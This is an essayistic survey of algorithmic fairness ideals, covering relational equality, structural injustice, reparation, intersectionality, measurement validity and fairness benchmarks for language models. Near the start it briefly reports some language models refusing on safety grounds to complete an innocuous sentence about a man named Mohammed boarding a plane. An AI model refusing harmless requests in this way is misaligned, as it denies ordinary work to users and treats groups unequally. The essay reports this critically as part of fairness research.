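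Other cases are harder to fix. After critics complained about a lack of diversity, Google made its Gemini model show a wider range of people, and the model then produced images of an Asian Nazi soldier and a Black woman as pope. Researchers found that some language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about a man named Mohammed boarding a plane, but completed one about a man named John with a trip to Hawaii. An auditor who only counted how often each group appeared, or how often a model described it negatively, would miss the problem in both cases.

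Kong gives two reasons why distributive equality can't cover these cases by counting respect among the goods to distribute. First, esteem and standing are relations between people, so nobody can divide them up. Second, the reason for giving everyone equal respect is that people are moral equals, which is already the relational ideal. The second reason is stronger, but it may also bring equal opportunity under the relational ideal, because moral equality is a reason to give people equal opportunities too. Some critics accordingly think that relational equality is enough by itself. Kong answers that theories with a single basic principle tend to neglect whatever they treat as secondary, as Marxists did when they treated racism and sexism as by-products of class. This is a good practical reason to consider both ideals, but it doesn't show that neither depends on the other.

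Kong wants companies to involve the affected groups from the start. LGBTQ creators sued YouTube, alleging that it flagged harmless videos as adult content if they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender". The creators suffered an allocative harm because they lost advertising revenue, and a representational harm because the flag marked them as indecent. Kong suggests that queer communities help decide which videos count as safe. Such participation can work on a large scale. More than 400 people from at least 20 countries built translation data for African languages through Masakhane, a volunteer project.

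### Structural injustice

*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) starts from an invented case. Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two, lives in a city where a technology company's arrival has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and other landlords are doing the same. She applies for a loan, and an algorithm that satisfies an equality of opportunity metric grants her the maximum amount. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice. Kasirzadeh expects Mandy to sink into debt and end up worse off.

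The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called situations like this "structural injustice". It exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power over them or a wide range of opportunities. Most people involved are pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. The landlords, the company and the city council all contribute to Mandy's situation, but blaming one of them wouldn't change it.

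Kong describes a real example that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss. Women who drove for Uber earned less than men, and a study attributed the gap to experience, speed and location, not to discrimination by the algorithm or customers. Barocas and colleagues objected that harassment may make women leave the platform before they gain experience, that people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and that fear for their safety may keep women away from the best-paid routes. To test these explanations, Uber would have to look beyond its pay formula and investigate why women leave and which trips they avoid.

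Young held that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each must do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. Kasirzadeh applies this to technology companies, arguing that before a company adopts a fairness metric, it should assess whether the metric does anything meaningful about the underlying injustice. In the case of Mandy's city, a company there should also consider its own effect on housing. Engineers are responsible too, both as citizens and through their work, and may be able to act through a union.

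The case shows that a fair loan rule isn't enough, but Kasirzadeh calls the rule's fairness "largely beside the point", which seems too strong. If the algorithm had refused Mandy and approved a man in the same position, she would have a complaint that cheaper housing wouldn't resolve. Elsewhere Kasirzadeh describes distributive and structural justice as complements, which is easier to defend. The criticism also applies mainly to distributive principles that cover only a single decision. Rawls's principles govern a society's major institutions, so his followers could also condemn the city's housing market.

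### Formal and substantive fairness

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) makes a similar criticism and derives specific reforms from it. Green calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines only the moment of decision. "Substantive algorithmic fairness" also considers the decision's consequences and the social hierarchies that existed before it.

Green's main example is the decision whether to jail a defendant before trial. A risk tool that never made a mistake would satisfy both ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's. But it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has created conditions in which they are more likely to reoffend. Green says this would punish Black communities for the injustice done to them. He doesn't think biased arrest records explain the whole difference in reoffending,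 so better data wouldn't solve the problem.

Green would have policymakers and computer scientists begin with two questions. Do the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy? Does the decision make that hierarchy worse? If both answers are no, the usual criteria are appropriate. Otherwise he recommends two kinds of reform, which he also applies to college admissions:

| | Jail before trial | College admissions |
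|---|---|---|
| Reduce the difference between groups before the decision ("relational response") | Extend access to education, welfare and affordable housing; decriminalise behaviour that the law made criminal in order to subjugate minorities | Distribute school resources more fairly; broaden what counts as academic achievement |
| Reduce the harm to people who get an unfavourable decision ("structural response") | Jail fewer people; give high-risk defendants support | Create more ways to live comfortably without a degree |

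Green asks only then whether an algorithm would help. Several US states use algorithms to clear criminal records faster, which probably benefits minority and low-income people most. A court could also use risk scores to decide who gets support instead of who goes to jail.

The conflict between fairness criteria depends on unequal base rates, so a reform that equalised reoffending rates would remove it. A reform that reduced the harm to defendants rated higher-risk would leave the conflict in place but make it matter less. If a court using COMPAS jailed these defendants for a week instead of a year, the gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would shrink from about eleven weeks to about a day and a half.

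"Escaping" the impossibility is therefore a generous description, because a court deciding cases now still faces unequal base rates. But jurisdictions can adopt the downstream reforms before society becomes more equal. Green reports that reoffending did not increase in several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. He also cites research in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect. The results from those jurisdictions provide little evidence about defendants charged with violence, who are the hardest cases.

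### Algorithmic reparation

Reparation normally means that a wrongdoer compensates those it has wronged. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) extend the idea to harms with no single culprit. They object to "algorithmic idealism", the practice of designing systems as if society already rewarded merit and only needed its remaining biases removed. They argue that algorithms should direct resources to people society has deprived.

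Davis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recruitment tool that Amazon began to develop in 2014. Amazon left gender out of the data, but the tool learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and lowered the scores of applicants who had, for instance, attended a women's college. Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would put gender back in and raise the scores of women, trans and nonbinary applicants. It might also lower scores for features associated with stereotypical white masculinity, and would take account of how gender combines with race, age and disability. If that proved unworkable, they argue, Amazon shouldn't use machine learning to hire at all. For COMPAS, they suggest requiring a higher score before the tool rates a Black defendant as high-risk, and adjusting for heavy policing of poor communities of colour.

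An institution following this approach would measure how much its decisions reduce inequality. In 2021 one of the three was leading a project to build auditing tools for that purpose. Davis and colleagues also want professional archivists to help select training data, and affected people to help design systems. They mention that the group Data for Black Lives was reportedly training former prisoners in data science.

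The proposal is more direct than Green's, but it changes only the decision, which he considers too narrow a target. A version of COMPAS with a higher threshold for Black defendants would still sort people into jail and release. It would also release more people who go on to reoffend, and supporters need some way to weigh the harm to their victims. Davis and colleagues recognise that US law often forbids the use of race or sex in such decisions, and they expect a backlash like the one against affirmative action. They don't specify how large the adjustments should be. That depends on what reparation is for, and Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about how to define reparation. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the approach in a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which argues that repair should replace fairness as the basis of algorithmic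 ethics.

### Intersectional fairness

Intersectionality is the idea that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine, so they cannot be fully understood separately. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in 1989, though the idea grew out of earlier activism by Black women. She discussed a lawsuit against General Motors by five Black women, who said the company had hired no Black women before 1964. It had hired white women and Black men, and the court refused to consider a claim that combined race and sex.

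Fairness tests can repeat the court's mistake. Suppose a lender approves every white man and every Black woman but refuses every white woman and every Black man. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, so separate tests for race and sex detect no disparity. Testing each combination would reveal the problem, but ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, many of them tiny. If an auditor has data on only 20 members of a group and the lender approved half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

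Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, don't think that more combinations would solve the problem. Researchers who study only the groups with enough data leave out the people most likely to suffer several kinds of disadvantage, and a table of groups doesn't show why they are disadvantaged. Building on Green's work, they propose ten desiderata, which they describe as minimal requirements and not a checklist:

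| Desideratum | What a developer or institution would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Question the neutrality of decisions | Ask whose experience counts as evidence, for instance whether a hiring model ignores skills gained by caring for relatives |
| 2. State one's own position | Publish the designers' social position and assumptions along with the model |
| 3. Use precise language | Write "racism" or "sexism" instead of "bias" |
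| 4. Question social categories | Record who defined each category and why; let people describe themselves |
| 5. Don't rank oppressions | Choose which groups to study by their situation, not by how much data exists |
| 6. Map power | Trace who controls the data and who gains or loses from the system |
| 7. Expect small changes to affect groups differently | Follow what happens to each group over time |
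| 8. Fit the purpose to the setting | Test the system where people will use it; consider other solutions, including not deploying it |
| 9. Examine privilege | Check whether the model overrates advantaged groups |
| 10. Use algorithms for change | Look for hidden discrimination and direct resources to those it affects |

Some of these desiderata imply specific measurements. Mirsch and colleagues cite a job-market programme that allocated its places fairly by the criteria applied, yet unemployment did not improve because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. Only an audit that followed participants afterwards could have detected this. To measure privilege, an auditor could compare how often a lender approves people in each group who will default. Equalized odds already compares that rate, but Mirsch and colleagues would treat a high rate for white men as an unearned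 advantage to investigate, not just as a difference from other groups. Other desiderata, such as the third, are hard to connect with any change in who is hired or refused.

### Whether developers can test for these ideals or act on them

Auditors can measure parts of these ideals, though a common objection is that they are too vague to test. Auditors can count how often a translation tool renders doctors as men, or how many days each group spends in jail before trial. But counting cannot determine whether a portrayal is demeaning or whether a disparity reflects a hierarchy. Kong grants that representational harms are often hard to formalize and offers the four forms as a guide to judgement. Kasirzadeh says that structural injustice still needs a more precise definition. Green acknowledges that his opening questions have no neutral answers and wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant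 say in answering them.

Green considers the lack of a blueprint a strength, because what reformers can achieve varies from place to place. He recommends the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's method of listing desirable reforms, keeping those that would probably work, and choosing from them those that could win enough support. Since each reform can help without the others, this is a good answer to the charge of utopianism, but a weaker one to the charge of vagueness. Kasirzadeh worries that companies use fairness metrics for "ethics washing", but a company can claim to promote equal standing even more easily, because no number could disprove the claim.

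The other objection is that developers can't control the causes of structural injustice. Northpointe can't build affordable housing or rewrite bail law, but none of these researchers says that it must. Kong explicitly denies that developers alone should bear the burden, and on Young's account, those with more power bear more responsibility. Mirsch and colleagues limit developers' duties to repairing the harms their system directly causes, and refusing or redirecting a project when the harm comes mainly from wider institutions. Courts and legislatures can do much more, so Green's reforms are better read as advice to them than to software companies.

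The duty to refuse could rule out almost any risk tool for courts, because wider institutions cause much of the racial disparity in reoffending. Judges would then decide alone, and they might be more biased. Green replies that reformers needn't choose between a flawed algorithm and the status quo, but a judge with a full docket tomorrow may have no third option. For that judge, the useful comparison is between decisions made with and without the tool. Green suggests experiments before deployment to see how people respond to an algorithm's advice. He notes that risk tools have not increased pretrial release as much as expected, largely because judges responded to the advice in harsh and racially biased ways.

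## Are the ideals stated precisely enough to be applied?

Critics often call the ideals of equal standing and structural justice too vague to test, but an ideal that comes with a formula can be imprecise too. The formula may be exact while the reasons for choosing it remain unclear. Critics make three separate charges:

- An ideal doesn't determine a metric, so two people can accept the same ideal and test for different things.
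- Researchers leave their moral assumptions unstated, so readers can't tell where a result applies.
- An ideal often gives no guidance on what to do when its parts conflict.

### One ideal, two verdicts

The ideal that group membership should be irrelevant can mean that groups have equal approval rates (a statistical reading) or that membership has no effect on decisions (a causal reading). Fazelpour and Lipton note that the same case can be fair under one reading and unfair under the other.

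Suppose again that people tend to move to the countryside as they get older, and that two lenders consider nothing but age and address. Of 100 city applicants, 80 are young and 20 are old. Of 100 rural applicants, 20 are young and 80 are old. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Lender P | Lender Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, young city applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate, old city applicants | 75% | 75% |
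| Approval rate, young rural applicants | 50% | 35% |
| Approval rate, old rural applicants | 75% | 60% |
| Approval rate, all city applicants | 55% | 55% |
| Approval rate, all rural applicants | 70% | 55% |
| Passes the statistical test | No | Yes |
| Passes the causal test | Yes | No |

Lender P ignores addresses and fails the statistical test. Lender Q lowers every rural applicant's chance by 15 percentage points but passes the test, because it also favours older people and its rural applicants are older. Most people would probably say Q departs further from the ideal, which supports the causal reading in this case. But a regulator can apply that reading only if it knows that age influences where people live and not the reverse.

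The weaker ideal permits a difference between groups if the decision's legitimate aim justifies it. It too can be stated statistically, as in equalized odds, or causally, as in the path-specific criteria.

A metric can also depart from the ideal it is meant to measure. Suppose an auditor multiplies each group's gap in approval rates by the group's share of the population, and accepts any result up to 0.01. A gap of 60 points for a group that makes up 1% of the population gives 0.006 and passes, while a gap of 3 points for half the population gives 0.015 and fails. The designers of such metrics mean to measure equality, which makes no exception for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects to metrics that tolerate severe discrimination as long as it affects few people.

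### Testing whether a metric measures fairness

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, which they call constructs. They test a measure for reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and validity (whether it measures the right thing). Jacobs and Wallach propose the same tests for algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. One of their examples of poor reliability is a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. It gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

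They distinguish seven aspects of validity. Several of their examples come from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a model that selected US patients for extra care. The model used higher expected costs as a measure of greater need.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Income, as a measure of socioeconomic status, ranks a chief executive above a barista |
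| Content | Does the measure capture what matters, and only that? | Medical costs depend on access to care as well as on need |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black, despite Black Americans' worse average health |
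| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Black and white patients with the same expected costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Students from wealthy families have low incomes but good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools taught to the test to raise their teachers' scores |

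Fairness is a construct too, and Jacobs and Wallach think parity metrics cover only part of it. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who describes four understandings of equal opportunity, and estimate that parity metrics could capture at most one or two.

They also distinguish two kinds of dispute. People who agree on what fairness is can still disagree about how to measure it, and they can make progress by testing their assumptions. ProPublica and Northpointe, however, disagreed about what fairness is, which is a dispute about values. Arguing in mathematical terms hid the choice between those values from the people whom COMPAS affects.

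The distinction is useful, but validity tests work better on the data behind a metric than on the metric itself. An auditor can investigate whether arrests are a good measure of crime, but can't test equal error rates as a measure of fairness in the same way, because testing convergent validity requires an established measure for comparison and fairness has none.

### Unstated moral assumptions

Researchers who prove theorems about learning algorithms list their mathematical assumptions, because a theorem is guaranteed to hold only when its assumptions do. Cooper (2020) argues in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that moral assumptions limit a result in the same way and deserve the same care. Cooper discusses two papers whose mathematics is sound but whose advice could make systems less fair.

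In one study, Srivastava and colleagues asked people which mathematical definition best matched their idea of fairness in a given setting, and recommended using that definition there. They called the work descriptive, but Cooper finds two moral assumptions in it: that people are good judges of fairness, and that they agree about it. Yet after decades of affirmative action in the US, Americans still disagree about whether it makes admissions and hiring fairer.

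In the other, Dutta and colleagues argued that making a model fairer often makes it less accurate because past disadvantage makes the data on some groups noisier, so the model has more trouble telling their good and bad risks apart. They proposed collecting more information about the disadvantaged group only, and showed that this would improve that group's results without affecting anyone else's. Cooper objects that they treat data collection as morally neutral. US authorities have a long history of monitoring minorities, including Black activists, Japanese Americans during the Second World War and Muslims since 2001. A lender that followed the advice would question disadvantaged applicants more closely than everyone else to treat them fairly.

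Cooper calls these results contradictions, which is a little strong. Srivastava and colleagues could reply that designers should defer to the public for democratic reasons, even if the public is sometimes wrong. Dutta and colleagues could limit their proposal to records that applicants volunteer because they expect to benefit, such as a history of paying rent on time. But both replies add a moral premise that readers may want to dispute, which they can do only if the authors state it.

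Cooper also suggests that researchers vary their moral assumptions to see whether their conclusions change, as they already do with mathematical ones. Dutta and colleagues could, for example, count each extra question as a burden on the applicant. If a small burden reversed their recommendation, a lender would know to be careful about following it.

Two papers can't show how common the problem is. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, examined 146 papers on "bias" in software that processes written language. They searched the field's main archive for papers available before May 2020, followed citations in both directions and checked the leading conferences. They compared the harm each paper gave as its motivation with the harm its method measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

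| Category | Motivation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with features of language linked to a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The mismatch between the harms papers warned about and those their methods addressed is largest for allocation. Many papers warned that biased software might, for instance, lead employers to reject good applicants, but only four had a method for measuring or reducing such harm. About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for their work and often treated bias as a source of errors. Papers also used the same term for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that a model associated African American names with unpleasant words, found different emotions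 in a sentence when the name changed, or rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. A method that fixes one of these problems may not help with the others.

Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Their survey is the best evidence that researchers left their moral assumptions unstated, but it describes the field as it was before chatbots came into wide use.

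*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences, such as sociology and law. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. Of the human sciences papers, 23 described fairness as a product of history and power. Valença and de Souza Santos argue that metrics miss harms like the deaths of several Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro after navigation software sent them through militia-controlled areas.

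The selection of papers probably exaggerates the contrast. One criterion for the human sciences papers was that they criticise engineers' approaches to fairness, and literature reviews are more likely to list definitions than to defend them. The counts are also not evidence that engineers could simply borrow a more precise ideal from the human sciences. Only three of the 25 papers treated fairness as an ethical principle for judging decisions, and the question about metrics didn't apply to any of them.

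### When the parts of an ideal conflict

Even when a researcher states every assumption, parts of the ideal may conflict. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that the actual world differs from a just one in many ways, and that removing every difference at once may be impossible, as the impossibility theorems show for parity criteria. A decision-maker therefore needs to know which differences matter most in a given case, which an instruction to reduce them all doesn't specify.

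Reporting every metric doesn't solve the problem either. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that an auditor with a full list of approval and error rates must still decide whether the rates are acceptable. They also compare choosing metrics to greenwashing, in which a company publishes the environmental figures it does well on. A lender with ten fairness metrics could similarly advertise the two it passes.

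Some of the ideals are more precise than others about how to weigh competing goals. Rawls ranks equal opportunity above the difference principle. Prioritarians can state how much extra weight the worst-off receive. Developers who look for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity criterion have, in effect, ranked parity above accuracy. The ideal is least precise when people say that a system should satisfy "fairness" and mean several parity criteria in no particular order.

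### Language models

A lender's model predicts repayment, so an auditor can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also drafts emails, tells stories and answers questions, and for most of this work there is no outcome Y. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that the established ideals don't carry over to such general-purpose models:

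- Removing group membership from the data is impossible because it runs all through ordinary text. In one of their examples, Alice has an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the explanation.
- Parity between groups has to hold in some population, but a model with users everywhere has no obvious one. A model that is fair in one place may be unfair in another.
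- Individual fairness would require a measure of similarity for every use, and counterfactual fairness a causal model for every use.
- Fairness doesn't carry over when developers combine models. A fair text model connected to a fair image model can still produce unfair pictures.

They add that correcting a model for one purpose can damage it for another. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy.

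These arguments apply to making a model fair in every use, not to making it fair in a particular one. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications has a defined outcome and can apply the usual tests. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating specific uses. They acknowledge that they haven't developed their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might avoid the problems, and that they don't measure how closely a model could satisfy each criterion.

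Developers test language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. More than half left it unclear whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. Some, for example, compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Completions that match actual employment patterns are accurate as a description but may be objectionable as an ideal, and these benchmarks don't specify which one they test.

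Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks that separate questions of fact from questions of value. One factual question is whether a synagogue that is hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. One question of value is whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Each benchmark has 1,000 questions for which the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 for which it treats them alike. They score models with two metrics:

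DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On the questions that call for a distinction between groups, A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it treats the groups alike. D + E is the number of times it picks a group when it should treat them alike. A model that picks the right group 600 times, and picks a group 200 times when it should treat them alike, scores 0.6 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on DiffAware.

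In tests of ten models in late 2024, the two that did best on older fairness benchmarks, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias nearly always lowered their DiffAware scores. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was.

The answer key in these benchmarks takes the place of Y. This works well for the factual questions, but for the others the key is a moral judgement, such as that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts than white ones. An opponent of affirmative action would write a different key. Wang and colleagues meet Cooper's demand by stating the values behind each benchmark. They don't claim that these values are beyond dispute, and they advise users to choose the benchmarks they agree with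 instead of averaging all eight.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but tend to default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether each case called for equal or different treatment and then answer the value question. This two-step method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In at least 38 of the 40, it did better than a prompt that only defined the two principles.

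So defining the principles helped less than making the model decide which one applied. An ideal with conflicting parts leaves that decision open. But a model can raise its DiffAware score by distinguishing between groups too often, and Wang and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging distinctions improved DiffAware and worsened CtxtAware. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first step didn't always improve its final answer.

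Open-ended writing poses a further problem, because the result of an audit can depend on which kind of text the auditor asks for. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often stereotyped keywords appeared and set the limit at 5%. The model exceeded the limit for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a memo for a human resources department.

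Both results may be true, since the model may stereotype people in fiction and not in memos. It would be a mistake to report either as a fact about the model in general. Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings and metrics they used and how they counted refusals. The treatment of refusals matters because an auditor who discards them can't detect that a model refuses some groups' requests more often.

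*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied two of the validity tests, convergent and discriminant, to 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often produced only weakly similar rankings. Ranking the models by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, gave an order closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

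In BBQ, a model reads about a scene, such as two people arriving at a lawyer's office, one of them in a wheelchair, and must say who was unable to understand the discussion. Often the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Careful reading is probably enough to get this right, which would explain the result. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues note that benchmarks may agree weakly because some are invalid or because their designers have different but legitimate ideas of the concept being measured. We can't tell which from the rankings alone, so the dispute about values that Jacobs and Wallach described remains.

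### Justifying a metric by its function

One reply to these criticisms is that an ideal should be general. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from the various conceptions of it, which are more specific interpretations. One concept can have several conceptions, and people can choose between them when they know the setting. The method has three steps:

1. Identify the concept's function, meaning the reason it is valuable to have it. For fairness, they suggest guiding how people deal with one another in a way that promotes social harmony and trust.
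2. Choose the conception that best serves this function in the setting.
3. Break the conception into measurable parts, and justify each part and its weight.

Their clearest example comes from Baumann and Loi's work on insurance. Insurance spreads costs over many people, which is a form of solidarity. Under "risk solidarity", everyone shares the costs, whatever their own risk, as in many health insurance schemes. Under "chance solidarity", people share the costs of bad luck only with others who face similar risks, as in car insurance.

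Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and men's claims average £600 a year and women's £400. Risk solidarity supports charging everyone £500. Under chance solidarity, that premium is unfair, because each woman pays £100 towards men's higher risk. Chance solidarity requires people who pay the same premium to have the same expected claims, whatever their sex. This requirement is the metric called sufficiency, so chance solidarity gives the insurer a reason for using it that it can explain to customers.

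The step from conception to metric is convincing, but the step from function to conception is weaker. Both kinds of solidarity aim to spread costs, so that aim can't determine which is right for car insurance. Social harmony isn't a clearer guide, since it might favour whatever arrangement the majority will tolerate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that a conception based on Rawls can conflict with chance solidarity, because the least advantaged may be better off if others subsidise their premiums. They expect such choices to remain difficult, and advise assessors to be open about which conception they adopt and why.

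They also warn against expecting one metric to cover a whole concept. An employer that hired by lottery would give every group an equal chance, but most people would still want it to consider merit. Measuring that would require a second metric, such as how well the people it hires do the job.

This reply largely answers the objection that an ideal doesn't determine a metric. General principles always need interpretation, and an auditor can defend a metric without proving that no other was possible. The objection still applies to anyone who presents one metric as the only meaning of fairness, or who reports a language model's result on one benchmark as a measure of its overall fairness.

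Researchers can fairly be criticised for leaving their assumptions unstated, but the fault is in their writing rather than in the ideals themselves. Blodgett and colleagues' survey supports this criticism for the years it covers, and Wang and colleagues show that researchers can avoid the problem with little effort. Conflicts within an ideal are harder to resolve. An insurer can fully state its conception of fairness and its reasons, and still have to decide whether low-risk drivers should subsidise high-risk ones. The insurer knows its customers and its product, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model would have to make such decisions for uses nobody has thought of yet.

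## Whose values and which claims the ideals leave out

A precisely specified ideal can still be too narrow. Critics say that the usual fairness ideals miss wrongs that involve no comparison between people, reflect the values of a few Western countries, and assume egalitarian politics. Each criticism needs its own kind of evidence. For instance, researchers can count American authors to show who wrote an ideal, but they need other evidence to show what is wrong with it.

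### Wrongs that need no comparison

In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that what people are due only sometimes depends on what others get. A worker who earns less than a colleague for the same job has a comparative complaint, while a worker whose employer never pays her has a noncomparative one, which would be just as strong if she were the only employee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division in US constitutional law. The equal protection clause mostly covers whether the state treats people as well as it treats others, and the due process clause covers whether it treats them as it should.

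Fazelpour and Lipton argue that nearly all fairness ideals are comparative. Their example is a judge who refuses parole to everyone. This judge approves 0% of every group, whether or not its members would reoffend, so the decisions satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Yet the judge has ignored the legally relevant facts, and some people stay in prison longer than they deserve.

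Auditors could catch this judge with figures they already have, if they looked at the level of each rate as well as the gap between groups. A true positive rate of 0% is alarming even if it is the same for every group. The judge would also fail the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed to prevent levelling down. But no rate would reveal a judge who released exactly the right people without reading their files or letting them speak. The prisoners could still complain that nobody heard them.

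The encyclopedia describes several complaints of this kind. People may object that a model is less accurate than it should be, that its predictions about them are based on what others did, that no human made the decision, or that nobody can explain it. Addressing one of these complaints can make comparative fairness worse. The encyclopedia cites research by Albright on judges who could override a risk tool's bail recommendations. The judges did so more often for Black defendants, demanding cash bail when the tool had not recommended it.

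Creel and Hellman also give the example of a borrower called Jamila. By chance, several Jamilas in a bank's records defaulted, so the bank's model treats the name as a bad sign. They argue that such an arbitrary refusal is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if all lenders use the same model or train their models on the same data, because Jamila then can't borrow anywhere. An auditor who examined each bank separately would not notice that the same person had been refused every time.

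One reply is that fairness is comparative by definition, so the parole judge is unjust but not unfair. The encyclopedia treats this as a dispute about words, and it is right that the complaint against the judge stands whichever word is used. But the word matters in practice, because a prison service that bought a tool certified as "fair" might reasonably assume that using it would not lead to arbitrary imprisonment.

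### Groups that the law does not list

Tests based on comparative ideals can also compare the wrong people. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of an employee who gets a worse appraisal because of their height or weight, although neither affects the job. The employee's complaint is comparative, but a test that covers only race, sex and other legally protected traits would miss it.

Machine learning makes the problem worse because a model can put people at a disadvantage for reasons no legislator thought of. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes popular Indian lending apps that judged people without a credit history by how they used their phones. Signs of good credit included calling one's parents daily, storing more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games. The first criterion would disadvantage people whose parents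 have died, who would have good reason to object but are not a protected group.

An auditor can't test every possible group. Fazelpour and Lipton's example suggests looking at traits that affect the decision but have no bearing on its purpose. This requires examining what the model uses, not just comparing results for a fixed list of groups.

Many laws protect disabled people, but Sambasivan and colleagues note that most fairness research concerns race and gender. Parity criteria also fit disability badly because disabled people differ so much from one another. Suppose an employer's software scores video interviews partly on eye contact and passes 40% of applicants without a disability. Of 100 disabled applicants, 80 use wheelchairs and 20 are blind. If the software passes 40 of the wheelchair users and rejects every blind applicant, it still passes 40% of disabled applicants and so satisfies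 statistical parity.

More detailed data would reveal the problem. A research plan summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* calls for representative data sets on people with disabilities, and for new techniques where existing ones fail them. But the blind applicants' main complaint is the noncomparative one that the employer owes them a test they can take. One of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described a similar case, in which a blind passenger asked to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the app offered no way to report it. A company that compared ratings of completed rides would have no record of this passenger.

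### Who writes the research and whom it studies

Much of the evidence for a Western bias consists of counts. For *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined the 416 papers published from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, psychologists' term for the unusual populations they mostly study. The country of the people studied was clear in 128 of the papers. Of these, 108 (84%) used data only about people in Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population, and 63% used data only about people in the United States. Nine used data only about people outside the West.

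These figures mainly show whose records researchers use. In 90 of the 128 papers, the people counted as participants came from ready-made data sets, most often a US income survey, the COMPAS data or a set of German credit records. Septiandri and colleagues counted a data set once for each paper that used it, so the 1,000 people in the German data became 13,000 participants. They recommend that researchers collect their own data from under-represented populations. That seems sensible, although the difference they found between ready-made and newly collected data was not statistically significant.

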